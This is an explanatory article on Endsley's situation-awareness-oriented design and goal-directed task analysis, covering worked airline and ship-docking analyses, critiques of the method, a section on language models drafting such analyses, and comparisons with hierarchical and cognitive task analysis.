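# Situation-awareness-oriented design and goal-directed task analysis

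## What situation awareness is and how the design method is organised

Situation-awareness-oriented design (SAOD) is a method for designing the displays, alarms and automation that people use to run complex systems such as airliners, power networks and air traffic control centres. Mica Endsley, an industrial engineer and former Chief Scientist of the United States Air Force, developed it from the late 1980s onwards. Situation awareness (SA) is roughly an operator's knowledge of what is going on, what it means and what will happen next. The designer works out what the operator needs to know to make decisions, builds the interface to supply that knowledge, and then tests whether people using the interface have it.

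The method is a response to an excess of data. *Designing for situation awareness in complex system* (Endsley, 2001) uses several incidents to explain why people had trouble coping with the volume of data that new technology gave them. *The Role of Situation Awareness and Cognitive Engineering in Future Weapon Requirements*, a set of slides by Endsley for the defence industry, describes an "information gap" between the data a system produces and the information a person needs. The operator has to close that gap alone by finding the relevant items, sorting them, combining them and working out what they imply, and each added sensor or screen increases this work.

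Endsley blames the habit of starting design from the technology. Engineers give each subsystem its own display, add each new system to the old ones, and leave the operator to work out the overall situation. When the operator gets it wrong, investigators record a human error. Endsley argues that moving everything on to a single screen doesn't solve this, because the screen may still show the wrong data, or the right data in a form the operator has to decode.

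### The three levels of awareness

In 1988, Endsley defined situation awareness as having three parts: perceiving what is present "within a volume of time and space", understanding what it means, and predicting how it will soon change. The "volume of time and space" limits awareness to the part of the world relevant to the task. A pilot needs to know about the air the aircraft will pass through in the next hour or so, but can ignore the weather on another continent. Pilots call this kind of awareness "staying ahead of the airplane".

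The example of an airliner approaching a storm shows how the parts of the definition fit together. *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for Commercial Airline Pilots* (Endsley, Farley and colleagues, 1998) uses this example, and its long list of what pilots need to know supplies the details.

Level 1 SA is perception. The pilot perceives the storm's location, altitude range, direction, speed and intensity, and how quickly the intensity is changing, as well as the aircraft's own position, heading, speed and fuel. The pilot cannot tell from any one of these facts alone whether there is a problem.

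Level 2 SA is comprehension, which means combining the facts in light of the pilot's goals. With a storm nearby, the pilot needs to understand how dangerous it is to the flight, how far away it is and on what bearing, which path would least expose the aircraft to bad weather, and how that path would affect fuel, schedule and passenger comfort. A novice may perceive everything an experienced pilot perceives but comprehend less, because the novice cannot yet combine the pieces.

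Level 3 SA is projection. The pilot works out what airspace will still be open for a diversion when the aircraft gets there, and where a turn might create a new conflict. Projection gives the pilot time to choose among several routes, whereas only one may be left if the pilot doesn't notice the problem until the aircraft reaches it.

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is not always clear. Endsley and colleagues put the potential for icing, thunderstorms and turbulence at Level 2, although these concern what may happen later. It makes little difference to a designer which level such an item is assigned to. The levels are more useful as a reminder that a display limited to Level 1 leaves most of the thinking to the operator.

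### Attention, memory and mental models

In the slides, Endsley calls the last 18 inches, between the display and the operator's mind, critical. Even when a system gathers and processes its data perfectly, the operator can attend to only a few things at once. Working memory, where people briefly hold and combine information while they think, is just as limited. A pilot who reads a storm's speed on one display and the aircraft's route on another has to hold both in working memory while relating them, and an interruption can make the pilot forget either one.

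Experienced people get round these limits by using mental models. A mental model is a person's lasting understanding of how a system works, which they use to interpret and predict its behaviour. Situation awareness, by contrast, is their picture of the current situation, such as the state of a flight at this minute. A pilot with a good model of how storms develop can look at a storm's position and growth rate and see, with little effort, that a route will soon close. Combining the information this way takes little working memory, which leaves more for other tasks. A wrong model is dangerous for the same reason, because the pilot can reach a wrong interpretation just as easily.

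In Endsley's account, a person's active goal determines which mental model they use, and the model directs their attention to the information the goal needs. This is goal-driven processing, as when a pilot who wants a way round a storm looks for open airspace. In data-driven processing, something in the surroundings, such as a warning light or an unexpected call from a controller, catches the pilot's attention and may show that another goal should now come first. People need to alternate between the two, because they miss signs that a goal is out of date if they only pursue goals, and finish nothing if they only react to signals.

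An accident that Endsley and colleagues recount shows the first of these failures. In December 1978 the crew of a DC-8 preparing to land at Portland, Oregon, had a problem with the landing gear and circled near the airport to diagnose it. The captain became absorbed in the diagnosis and stopped pursuing the goal that the fuel information served, so he failed to recognise that fuel was running low, despite indications from the crew. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

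They conclude that no element of the situation ever becomes irrelevant, only secondary for a time, as weather does on a clear day. The pilot still needs some awareness of secondary elements to notice when one stops being secondary. This makes the designer's job harder, because a display that showed only what the current goal required would have helped the Portland captain with the landing gear but not with the fuel.

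### Why good decision-makers still fail

Endsley treats situation awareness, decision making and action as separate stages, each of which can fail separately. An inexperienced pilot may understand exactly what a storm is doing but not know the right response. A highly trained pilot who knows every response may still choose the wrong one because their understanding of the situation is incomplete or false. Rules and procedures don't prevent this second kind of error, since the pilot has to recognise the situation before choosing the procedure that fits it.

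Endsley reviewed four years of official investigation reports on accidents involving major American airlines. Human error played a substantial part in 71% of the accidents, and 88% of those involved a problem with situation awareness. Of the 32 awareness errors Endsley identified, 23 were failures of perception, seven of comprehension and two of projection. Endsley and colleagues conclude that in most serious accidents the crew could have chosen and carried out the right action if they had understood their situation.

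Much of the case for the method rests on that conclusion, but the figures behind it are weaker than their later use implies. Thirty-two errors is a small sample. Anyone coding an accident report also knows how the flight ended, which makes a missed reading look more obvious than it was in the cockpit. The count may also understate how hard comprehension and projection are, because a crew that never noticed a reading had no chance to misinterpret it. Endsley's slides attribute "as much as 88%" of human error to problems with awareness and omit the figure's restriction to airline accidents.

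Another figure in the slides is more useful to a designer. In a breakdown of errors by pilots and air traffic controllers, Endsley attributes about half of the perception failures to people not monitoring or observing data that was present, most often because another task had distracted them. These people needed the important item to get their attention while they were busy, and more data would not have helped them.

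### The three parts of the method

*Design*, a web page from SA Technologies, the consultancy whose president is Endsley, presents situation-awareness-oriented design (SAOD) as requirements analysis, design principles and measurement, in that order.

Requirements analysis uses goal-directed task analysis (GDTA), a series of interviews that identifies the operator's goals, the decisions each goal involves and the awareness each decision requires. SA requirements are the pieces of changing information, each at one of the three levels, that the operator needs for a decision. They exclude fixed knowledge, such as the wording of a procedure. For example, one decision involved in avoiding hazardous weather is which way to go round the storm. Its requirements include the storm's direction of movement (Level 1) and the path of least exposure (Level 2).

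In the second part, the designer turns the requirements into an interface using a set of principles. The first two in Endsley's slides are to organise information around goals and to present Level 2 information directly. In the storm example, a designer applying them would draw the path of least exposure on the map, whereas a conventional display might show the radar picture and the route and leave the pilot to find the path. Further groups of principles deal with uncertainty, complexity, alarms, automation, teams and remotely operated vehicles. The designer can also check a draft against a list of eight "SA demons", conditions that commonly undermine awareness. These principles supplement ordinary ergonomics, which is still needed so that the operator can read the text and reach the controls.

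The method includes its own test of the resulting design, called SAGAT. Evaluators freeze a simulation, blank the displays and ask the operator questions about the situation. Asking directly has an advantage over watching performance alone, because a pilot may get past a storm by luck. SA Technologies, the vendor of SAGAT, describes it as carefully validated.

The analysis comes first because, as Endsley states in *Determining SA Requirements*, a designer cannot support awareness in a field before understanding what awareness consists of there. The resulting list of requirements then determines both what the display shows and which questions the test includes. Using the same list for both makes the method coherent but also creates a weakness. If the interviews miss a requirement, the display and the test will probably both omit it, so operators may score well on an interface that lacks information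 they need.

In practice, the parts of the design method overlap. Endsley's slides place testing at every stage, from rapid prototypes through simulation to field trials. After a poor result at any stage, the designer returns to the interface while changes are still inexpensive.

### From military cockpits to a general method

Endsley first analysed what situation awareness consists of for military aircrews, including fighter crews, in 1989 and 1993. Endsley and colleagues credit the goal-directed procedure to the 1993 analysis. Studies of air traffic control followed in 1994 and 1995. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology then produced the 1998 analysis of airline pilots, with NASA funding. Earlier task analyses of airliners mostly recorded how crews carried out tasks on particular aircraft models. They contained little about why a pilot looked at a display or what the pilot did with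 the reading.

*Designing for situation awareness* (Endsley, Bolté and Jones, 2003) is a textbook based on this work. Its three parts explain situation awareness, show how to design for it and complete the design cycle. The second edition (Endsley and Jones, 2012) contains 50 design principles and adds chapters on training and on unmanned and remotely operated vehicles.

The third edition of *Designing for Situation Awareness* (Endsley and Jones, 2025) has 562 pages, compared with 333 in the original, and now includes 60 principles. It also presents the method as a complement to agile development, in which teams build and revise software in short cycles. A part on complex domains has chapters on driving, healthcare, command and control, and augmented reality, which overlays information on the user's view of the world. The chapter on automation, now titled "Automation, AI and Situation Awareness",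 covers artificial intelligence.

That placement fits Endsley's view, held since at least the airline study, that automation adds SA requirements and removes almost none. An autopilot may hold the aircraft on course, but the pilot remains responsible for the course and so still needs to know what both the aircraft and the autopilot are doing.

The method's unit of analysis has also remained the single operator. Most airline cockpits hold two or more people, yet Endsley and colleagues wrote their analysis from the point of view of the pilot flying, and Endsley's slides locate situation awareness only "in the mind of the operator". Proponents of distributed situation awareness, including Neville Stanton, dispute this. They treat awareness as a property of the whole system of people and devices, none of which needs to hold the full picture. A designer who agreed with them would put less effort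 into giving each person a full picture and more into making sure the right information passes between people and machines when they need it.

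## Carrying out a goal-directed task analysis

A GDTA produces a chart with the operator's overall goal at the top and the main goals and subgoals below it. Each subgoal is followed by the decisions it involves, and each decision by its SA requirements, sorted by level. Most of the content comes from interviews, so the chart depends heavily on whom the analyst interviews, what questions they ask and how they arrange the answers.

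Debra Jones and Endsley set out the procedure in eight steps in a chapter of Hoffman's *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005), a handbook of methods for studying expert work. Analysts have since adapted it to medicine, shipping and firefighting. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) makes it the first step in assessing people who control groups of robots.

### From documents to a validated chart

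The analyst begins by reading job descriptions, manuals and performance standards, so that the expert does not have to spend the interview explaining basic terms. However, an analyst who has already decided from the manuals what the goals are may ask only questions that confirm those goals.

The analyst next interviews the experts one at a time, because in a joint interview the more talkative expert may drown out the other and disagreements can get in the way. After asking about the expert's experience, the analyst asks about the overall goals of the job. Jones and Endsley recommend sending two interviewers, so that one can keep asking questions while the other goes through the notes. They suggest limiting each session to two hours and holding only a few a day, since the analyst needs time between sessions to update the chart.

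The third step is to draft the goal hierarchy. The analyst can sort the interview notes into categories, with a page for each, and see which look like goals. Most jobs have three to six main goals. The analyst numbers the goals and subgoals (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) to make them easier to discuss, but the numbers don't indicate order or importance. The analyst usually finishes the first draft with more questions than answers, so there is little point in perfecting it.

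The analyst then adds the decisions, phrased as questions that the operator can answer only by combining several pieces of information. For an army officer, one such question is "How will enemy courses of action affect friendly objectives?"

To find the SA requirements for a decision, the analyst works upwards and downwards from what the expert says. Experts often name raw data, such as altitude, so the analyst asks why they need it. A pilot uses altitude to judge the deviation from the assigned altitude and the clearance above terrain, which are both Level 2 SA. An officer who wants to know the enemy's strengths has started at a higher level, so the analyst asks what facts about the enemy go into that judgement. For Level 3, the analyst listens for predictions. An officer who wonders where the enemy will strike next needs a projected location of the attack.

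Some groups of requirements, such as weather, come up under many goals. The analyst defines each group once and refers to it by name elsewhere. This keeps the chart shorter and ensures that no item is left out under one of the goals.

The analyst then takes the draft chart back to the experts one part at a time, because the whole chart tends to overwhelm people. The analyst asks what else they would need to know to answer each question, and revises the chart before showing it to the next person. Interviewing commonly takes three to ten sessions.

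Finally, a larger group of experts checks the chart for errors and omissions. If one reviewer never uses an item but others do, the item stays, since the design has to cover everything the job may involve. The analyst can also watch experienced people at work or in a simulator and try to trace each action back to the chart. If an operator looks for something that isn't on the chart, the chart is probably missing a requirement.

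### Rules that beginners break

The analysis records goals rather than tasks, because tasks such as filling in a report or phoning a colleague change with the equipment. A crew navigates differently in an automated cockpit than in an older one, but in both it needs to know where the aircraft is and how far it has strayed from its course. When an expert mentions a task, the analyst should ask what goal it serves and record that.

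A piece of information, such as wind speed, belongs at the bottom of the chart, under whichever decisions depend on it, so "Know the wind speed" is not a goal. The same applies to any question that a single fact would answer.

The analyst also has to ignore current technology. The chart lists what operators would ideally like to know, even if no existing system can supply it, and leaves out how they obtain it. If the analyst asked only about available information, the chart would just describe the current displays, and the designer couldn't use it to find out what they lack.

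A goal-directed task analysis also leaves out fixed knowledge, though it is not always easy to tell what counts as fixed. A runway's length doesn't change during a flight, but Endsley and colleagues include it in their airline analysis, presumably because the runway assigned to the flight can change.

The method's creators do not always follow their own advice to avoid decisions that the operator could answer with yes or no. One of Jones and Endsley's sample charts includes the question "Can I safely deploy my assets?", and the airline analysis contains dozens of such questions. The wording probably does little harm as long as the analyst goes on to identify the information the answer depends on.

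### The airline-pilot analysis of 1998

For the airline analysis, Endsley and colleagues started from two existing documents, a job analysis of current airline pilots and a study of future flight decks. They used these to draw up questions and to check that they covered the whole job. They then separately interviewed two working airline pilots, who had 12 and 15 years of commercial experience, over many sessions of one to four hours. They established the overall goals in early sessions, then took one major goal in each later session, such as avoiding hazardous weather, and worked down to the requirements.

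Both pilots corrected the draft until they were satisfied with it. The team then sent it to ten other airline pilots and asked whether any goals, decisions or information were missing. It told them to consider what they wanted to know, not just what was available. Six of the ten replied.

The two interviewees worked for different airlines. One tended to follow the airline's flight plan, while the other relied more on personal judgement. Both still agreed on which questions a pilot has to ask about a flight plan and what information answers them. This is some evidence that a chart of goals can apply to people who work differently.

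The overall goal is to get the aircraft from origin to destination, and the pilots attached five objectives to it: safety, legality, passenger comfort and service, schedule, and efficiency. These often conflict; for example, flying faster to keep to the schedule may waste fuel. Safety almost always comes first and legality second, but pilots constantly trade off the other three against each other. The analysis applies the objectives to four task areas: choosing the best path, flying it, managing resources, and satisfying the customer.

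The table shows one branch of the chart, starting from the second of these areas. A clearance is a controller's authorisation to fly in a specified way, such as on a particular route or at a particular altitude.

| Part of the chart | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main goal (2) | Execute the desired flight path safely, efficiently and with ride comfort |
| Subgoal (2.3) | Avoid conflicts |
| Subgoal (2.3.3) | Avoid other aircraft |
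| Subgoal (2.3.3.1) | Conform to the controller's clearance and instructions |
| Decision | Is a change needed to meet the clearance? |
| Level 3 SA | Projected deviation from the clearance |
| Level 2 SA | Current deviation from the assigned altitude |
| Level 1 SA | Current altitude, assigned altitude, rate of change of altitude |

Suppose a controller has cleared an aircraft to climb to 12,000 feet. It is at 11,400 feet and climbing at 2,000 feet per minute. These are the Level 1 facts. At Level 2, the pilot understands that the aircraft is 600 feet below its assigned altitude and still has to climb. At Level 3, the pilot projects that in 30 seconds the aircraft will be 400 feet too high unless it levels off. The full branch has similar entries for heading, speed, spacing and arrival time at a point on the route, and also lists the time available to meet the clearance.

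These requirements stay on the list even when an autopilot levels the aircraft off, because the pilot is still responsible for the result. Endsley and colleagues also include separate branches for automation. One covers whether the pilot has programmed the navigation system to match the flight plan. Another covers how much automation to use, which depends on how reliable it is, how long it takes to program and monitor, and how relying on it affects the crew's skills.

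A requirement can stay on the list without being displayed all the time. For some subgoals, an indication that the system is working properly may be enough to tell the pilot that no action is needed. If responsibility for a goal actually passed to someone else, the pilot would have much less need for the information.

### Finding what pilots and controllers both need

Responsibility for a task affects what people need to know, as the work of keeping aircraft apart shows. Controllers traditionally directed this work and pilots followed their instructions, so pilots had little need to know about the surrounding traffic. By the late 1990s, new technology and proposals to let pilots choose their own routes were starting to change this. *Shared Situation Awareness in the Flight Deck-ATC System* (Endsley, Hansman and Farley, 1998) compared the airline chart with a 1994 analysis of controllers who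 handle aircraft between airports, to find out what pilots and controllers would both need to know.

The researchers matched the goals in the pilots' and controllers' charts, then compared the requirements under each pair to find the ones both groups share. They also looked at how each group obtains the information today. The charts were very similar at the top, since both pilots and controllers want to avoid traffic and bad weather and to handle emergencies, but they differed further down.

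For example, pilots given a clearance want to know how much time they have to comply. That item does not appear in the controllers' chart, and controllers rarely mention it over the radio beyond conveying some urgency, so pilots have to work it out. Controllers often have poor information about the winds and the aircraft's capabilities, which they need to judge whether the aircraft can comply. The researchers call this an "information gap". The pilot analysis alone would have shown that pilots need to know the time available, but not that controllers don't think of it as something to pass on.

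Even where controllers and pilots share a goal, they may need the information in different forms. Controllers judge vertical and horizontal separation separately, comparing each with a fixed limit, while pilots appeared to make a single judgement without fixed limits. Giving both the same traffic data would therefore meet a shared Level 1 requirement but could still leave one of them to work out the Level 2 answer.

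The researchers then tested shared weather and traffic displays in a simulator. Controllers noticed half of the planned weather problems without a weather display and all of them with one. Pilots and controllers also negotiated slightly more over routes when they shared the information. Only two pairs took part, so the experiment is best read as an example of how a list of shared requirements can lead to a design to test.

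### The ship-docking analysis of 2021

While the airline analysis covers a whole profession, *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking* (Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin, 2021) applies the method to a single manoeuvre, docking at wharf 16 in Trois-Rivières, Quebec. The wharf is perpendicular to the Saint Lawrence River, so a ship must turn 90 degrees to dock. A licensed local pilot must take charge of the ship in this part of the river.

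The team interviewed eight of these pilots, who had an average of 13.9 years' experience, in video calls lasting one to two hours each. Another expert had helped the team draw up an interview guide and a hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a job into its component operations. The pilots watched a recording of a docking to help them remember what they do, and commented on a draft of the chart.

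The finished analysis has eight main goals, 50 subgoals and decisions, and 116 requirements, of which 80 are at Level 1, 26 at Level 2 and 10 at Level 3. For the turn into the basin, for instance, the pilot needs to perceive the wind, the current and the ship's position and speed. The pilot uses these to judge how far the ship will drift and how sharply it will turn, and to project its position and speed during the turn.

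Some of the entries break the rules described above. "Moor the tugs to the vessel" is listed as a main goal, although it is a task. Another main goal is to turn the ship through 180 degrees to face the current, but Haffaci and colleagues report that pilots coming downstream have two ways of docking, and only one includes this turn. The Level 1 entries for the decision about where to begin the final turn are looking outside, the electronic chart and reports from the officer at the bow. A designer can learn from these sources of information what pilots consult, but not what they are looking for.

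These lapses matter because the team planned to turn the requirements into questions to test pilots' awareness. An evaluator can ask a pilot how far the ship is from the point where the turn should begin, but "electronic chart" doesn't suggest any question about the situation.

The large share of Level 1 items may also be partly due to the interviews. Experts tend to describe raw data unless the interviewer keeps asking what they use it for, so the number of requirements at each level depends on the questioning as well as the job.

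### How far to trust the result

Both analyses depend on few people. Two pilots largely determined the structure of the airline chart. The six reviewers could correct it, but people reviewing a long, finished document are more likely to add a missing item than to question how it divides up the job. The docking study drew on more pilots, but all were senior, and Haffaci and colleagues acknowledge that less experienced pilots may attend to different things.

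Neither study could check what the experts said against what they do. The airline team used documents, interviews and written reviews. The docking team had hoped to observe pilots at work, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented it. This is a serious limitation, because skilled people do some things without being able to describe them. For example, a pilot may judge drift from the movement of the shoreline but never think to mention it in an interview.

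Endsley and colleagues list what pilots would need for perfect awareness as a goal for designers, and accept that pilots routinely work with less. The list is useful because it includes items, such as the time available to meet a clearance, that would never appear in an inventory of existing displays. But it doesn't show designers which items would prevent accidents and which would merely be nice to have.

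The analysis doesn't rank the goals either, because priorities change from one minute to the next and a fixed ranking would often be wrong. But a designer with limited screen space still has to decide what to display most prominently. The airline report notes that heading, altitude and airspeed matter during almost the whole flight, while taxiway information matters only briefly. Designers need much more of this kind of detail and have to gather it separately.

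The analyst also influences the result. Jones and Endsley admit to "a fair degree of subjectivity" on the part of both analyst and experts, and add that all methods of this type share the problem. They give much more instruction on conducting interviews than on turning the notes into a hierarchy. In *Goal Directed Task Analysis*, a discussion on a forum for human-factors specialists, Dulude (2024) asked how others did this, having found no details in the literature. Endsley replied that the team usually drafts a structure from the first interview and background knowledge, then uses later interviews to fill gaps and rearrange it. This is efficient, but it gives the first expert a lot of influence over what the analyst asks everyone else. Another practitioner, Guliz Tokadli, described tagging the source material in software and reviewing the coding with engineers from other disciplines. This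 takes longer, but it lets other people check how a statement became a goal.

Reliability could be tested by having two teams analyse the same job independently and comparing their charts. Neither the airline team nor the docking team reports doing this. Haffaci and colleagues call GDTA a reliable method, but their source for this is the textbook by Endsley and Jones, which teaches it. Without such a test, it is reasonable to believe that an item confirmed by several experts is a real requirement, but much less reasonable to believe that the list is complete.

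### Nasser-Dine's attempt to make the method systematic

*A Systematic Method to Perform Goal Directed Task Analysis*, a doctoral thesis from Montreal (Nasser-Dine, 2021), is the most thorough critique of the procedure. Nasser-Dine reviewed 87 papers on GDTA published between 1993 and 2019 and found that none stated explicit rules for deciding which level a requirement belongs to.

The thesis gives examples of the resulting confusion. An analysis of army platoon leaders puts "enemy strength" at Level 2 and "enemy combat power" at Level 3 without explaining the difference. The 1994 analysis of controllers puts "projected time in airspace" at Level 2, although it is a projection. One study also puts fuel sufficiency at Level 2, but judging it requires estimating how much fuel the rest of the flight will burn.

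This would not trouble Jones and Endsley, who advise analysts not to worry much about the levels. Nasser-Dine replies that the levels matter once the design is being tested. Operators who fail to perceive something may need a better alert, while a failure of projection calls for a display that shows predictions, so an evaluator who has filed the item under the wrong level may choose the wrong remedy. This is a fair point about testing, but a careful evaluator could avoid the mistake by looking at the item itself rather than its label.

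Nasser-Dine's solution borrows from ISO 15939, an international standard for measurement in systems and software engineering, which describes how to turn raw measurements into information that supports a decision. The thesis matches the standard's terms to the three levels of awareness, so an analyst can classify a requirement by how it is produced. The thesis later extends this into a full method with explicit steps from goals to requirements.

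Nasser-Dine successfully applied the classification rules to parts of two published analyses, one about keeping aircraft vertically separated and one about predicting enemy behaviour. This shows that the rules are usable, but not that two analysts using them would agree. The classification also takes the list of requirements as given, so analysts can use it to move a misplaced item to the right level but not to find one that no expert mentioned. For a designer, a missing requirement is usually a worse error than a misplaced one.

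### Using language models to draft or check the analysis

Sorting interview notes into goals is slow work that a language model might do. *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025) describes a method for doing something similar in software projects, where analysts interview the people who will use or pay for a system. The model extracts goals from each transcript ten times, because its answers vary between runs. The method then groups the duplicates, keeps one goal from each group and arranges the results in a hierarchy. It also adds a few goals that nobody mentioned, as headings for similar ones.

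Repeating the extraction helps with random variation, but even ten repetitions may miss a kind of goal that the model consistently overlooks. Goals that the model adds would need particular care in a GDTA, because a plausible invented heading looks the same on the chart as one from an expert. The analyst would have to mark it and ask the experts about it at the next interview.

Tests on related methods suggest what else could go wrong. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, had Claude Opus 4.1 analyse how operators might err during an accident at a nuclear power plant. Two specialists in the method reviewed the result and found that the model knew the domain well but had left out formal steps of the task analysis. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out two established safety analysis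 methods alone and found weaknesses in the work of both models. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies, and neither study tested GDTA, so the results can guide what to check but can't be used to estimate how often a current model would fail.

Skipped steps would be especially damaging in a GDTA. A model can use manuals and published analyses to write a convincing list of what pilots need, but manuals mostly describe procedures for existing equipment. Analysts interview operators to find out what they want to know and cannot currently get. A model seems better suited to checking a draft that an analyst has built from those interviews. It could look for tasks listed as goals or equipment listed as information, both of which appear in the docking chart.

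## Choosing between goal-directed, hierarchical and cognitive task analysis

A GDTA chart lists what an operator needs to know, but not the order in which the operator works, and it contains little about how an expert recognises that a situation has changed. Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) supplies the order by breaking a job into operations and giving the rules for carrying them out. Cognitive task analysis, a family of over 100 methods for finding out what thinking a job demands, can describe the expert's judgement. GDTA is one of these methods, but it begins with goals rather than with particular cases an expert has handled, as other methods in the family do.

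### Hierarchical task analysis

John Annett, a British psychologist, helped develop hierarchical task analysis (HTA) in the 1960s for training operators in steel and petrochemical plants. Older methods recorded workers' movements, which suited repetitive manual jobs but not jobs that were mostly monitoring and deciding. In *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, Annett (2003) describes the method as a search for the places where a job could go wrong.

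The unit of analysis is the operation, which has four parts. The goal is the state the operator wants, the input is the circumstance that activates the goal, the action is what the operator does, and the feedback shows whether the goal has been reached. For someone hammering a nail, the goal is a nail flush with the wood, the input is a nail that sticks out, and the feedback is seeing that the nail is flush. Annett thinks analysts neglect feedback because they write "do x" when they should write "achieve state x". In a chemical plant, an operator may cool a vessel and find out only from a later laboratory test whether the product changed.

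In hierarchical task analysis, the analyst splits each operation into smaller ones that don't overlap and that together cover the whole. A plan states when to do each one. Many plans are fixed sequences, where the main danger is forgetting a step. Others are rules for choosing which operation to do, such as how a cashier handles different kinds of payment, and the operator may apply the wrong rule. A plan may also require two operations at once, which can distract or overload the operator, as when a warship's crew scans for new submarines while classifying the contacts it already has.

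An analyst could keep splitting operations indefinitely, so hierarchical task analysis has a stopping rule. The analyst estimates the probability that an operation will fail and multiplies it by the severity of the consequences. If the result is acceptably low, the analyst doesn't split that operation further. Both estimates are often guesses, but the rule still directs effort to the parts of the job that matter most.

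The reason for concentrating effort this way is statistical. If a system's sources of error are independent, their variances add. Two sources with standard deviations of 10 and 2, for example, give a total variance of 10² + 2² = 104. Removing the smaller source reduces the total only to 100, while halving the larger one reduces it to 5² + 2² = 29.

HTA is hard to learn. Annett reports that nine engineering students spent up to four hours learning 11 methods and then used each to evaluate a car radio. HTA took them the longest. In another study, students analysed how to paint a door or make a cup of tea, and most struggled to build an adequate hierarchy until they had more training. The usual diagrams and tables may be part of the problem. Huddlestone and Stanton, in *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies*, identify features that may make them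 difficult to read and construct.

### Interviews about real and simulated incidents

The critical decision method is an interview about one difficult incident that the expert handled personally. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions in real working conditions, published it with colleagues in 1989. Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit*, a guide from the American research organisation MITRE, divide the interview into four passes through the incident:

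1. The expert tells the story from beginning to end.
2. The interviewer builds a timeline and marks each point where the expert made a decision or came to see the situation differently.
3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what information they used and what they were trying to achieve.
4. The interviewer changes the facts, for example by asking what the expert would have done if they had lost contact with the team.

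The interview usually takes 90 minutes to two hours, sometimes longer. It relies on experts remembering unusual cases in detail, which is easier for them than describing their skill in general. As an example of expert knowledge that manuals leave out, Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the visible floors of the buildings. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch.

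There is some evidence that the interviews are reliable. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, cites research in which people described the same incident the same way three and five months after the first interview. In another study, independent nurses judged the findings from such interviews accurate, and the findings included skills missing from the existing training materials. However, a consistent account can still be wrong, and experts may not know what they rely on. Annett describes skilled operators who couldn't say what they based an important decision on. An experiment that blocked different sources of information showed that they were unconsciously listening to the machinery, although they might have been expected to look at the product.

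Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA) is a simpler alternative. Laura Militello led its development at Klein's company for the US Navy, whose course designers had no time for a long apprenticeship in interviewing. Beginners had trouble getting an expert to choose a useful incident and tell it in order, so ACTA replaces the single long interview with three more structured ones:

- **Task diagram:** The expert divides the job into three to six steps and picks out those that need difficult thinking.
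- **Knowledge audit:** The interviewer asks for short examples of different kinds of expertise, such as noticing an anomaly or realising that the equipment is misleading. For each example, the interviewer asks which cues the expert used and why a novice would find it hard.
- **Simulation interview:** The expert works through a prepared scenario, which can be as simple as a page of text. The interviewer then asks about each major event, including how the expert assessed it and what mistakes a less experienced person might make.

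The team tested ACTA on graduate students who were new to cognitive task analysis. After a six-hour workshop, 12 of them interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic-warfare technicians. Cognitive psychologists and specialists in the two jobs rated the resulting materials, and Militello reports that the students obtained accurate and relevant information about experts' thinking. The ratings don't show how much the students missed, or whether the materials would improve trainees' performance.

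The simpler method also provides somewhat less depth. In *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997) acknowledge that examples from the knowledge audit often lack the detail of a full incident account and give less sense of how events unfolded. They designed ACTA for training and left its use in interface design to future research.

### Diverting a flight: one task, three analyses

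An invented case shows how the results differ. Thunderstorms close an airport just before an airliner is due to land. The crew can circle until the storms pass or divert to another airport 30 minutes away. The aircraft has 4,000 kg of fuel and burns 40 kg a minute, and the crew wants to land with at least 1,200 kg left.

In a GDTA, the goal is to land safely at the most suitable airport, and one of the decisions is "How long can we wait before diverting?" The Level 1 requirements include the fuel on board, the rate of use and the flying time to the other airport. At Level 2, the pilot understands that 1,600 kg of fuel is available for waiting, after setting aside 1,200 kg for the diversion and another 1,200 kg for the reserve. At Level 3, the pilot projects that the aircraft must leave within 40 minutes, and considers whether the storm will have cleared by then. A designer could show the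 40 minutes as a countdown. But the GDTA chart wouldn't show that the crew has to work all this out while flying the aircraft and talking to controllers.

An HTA shows this competing work. Its main operations are to choose an airport, obtain a clearance, enter the new route in the navigation system and brief the cabin crew. The plan is to do the first three in order and the briefing when time allows, while one pilot flies the aircraft throughout. For entering the route, the input is the new clearance and the feedback is a matching route on the map. If the crew leaves in a point from the old route, the aircraft may turn back towards the storm. Because that mistake would be serious, the analyst examines this operation in more detail, but can leave the announcement to passengers as it is. The HTA is weakest on "choose an airport", a single operation that contains most of the thinking. The analyst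 can expand it into decision rules, but HTA provides no particular way of getting those rules from an expert.

In the critical decision method, the analyst asks a captain about a real diversion. Suppose the captain diverted after waiting 15 minutes, despite having enough fuel to wait 40. The captain explains that several other crews had asked over the radio for the same airport, which would soon run out of parking space. An analyst might never hear about this cue in an interview about goals. But the captain's story covers only one diversion, so it would reveal little about what a crew needs when a passenger falls ill.

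| Method | What it finds in this case | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| GDTA | Fuel available for waiting, the latest time to leave, the expected weather on arrival | The order of the steps, competing work, cues that experts don't think to mention |
| HTA | The sequence of operations, the need to fly and replan at once, the danger of a wrong route entry | How the captain judges the storm, information that doesn't belong to any one step |
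| Critical decision method | The radio calls that led the captain to leave early, the options the captain rejected | Other kinds of diversion, routine steps, anything the captain has forgotten |

Findings from one method can fill gaps in another. After hearing the captain's story, the analyst could add "projected demand for the other airport" to the GDTA as a Level 3 requirement, then ask other pilots whether they would want to know it.

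### What published comparisons and combinations have found

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of GDTA with HTA or the critical decision method on the same job. The nearest comparisons involve cognitive work analysis, which starts from the constraints on a system instead of the operator's goals. *Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis* (2010) compares the two methods' theory, procedures and possible contributions to design, using analyses of one planning tool for military helicopter missions. Such a comparison can show how the methods' outputs differ, but not which method would lead to a better tool.

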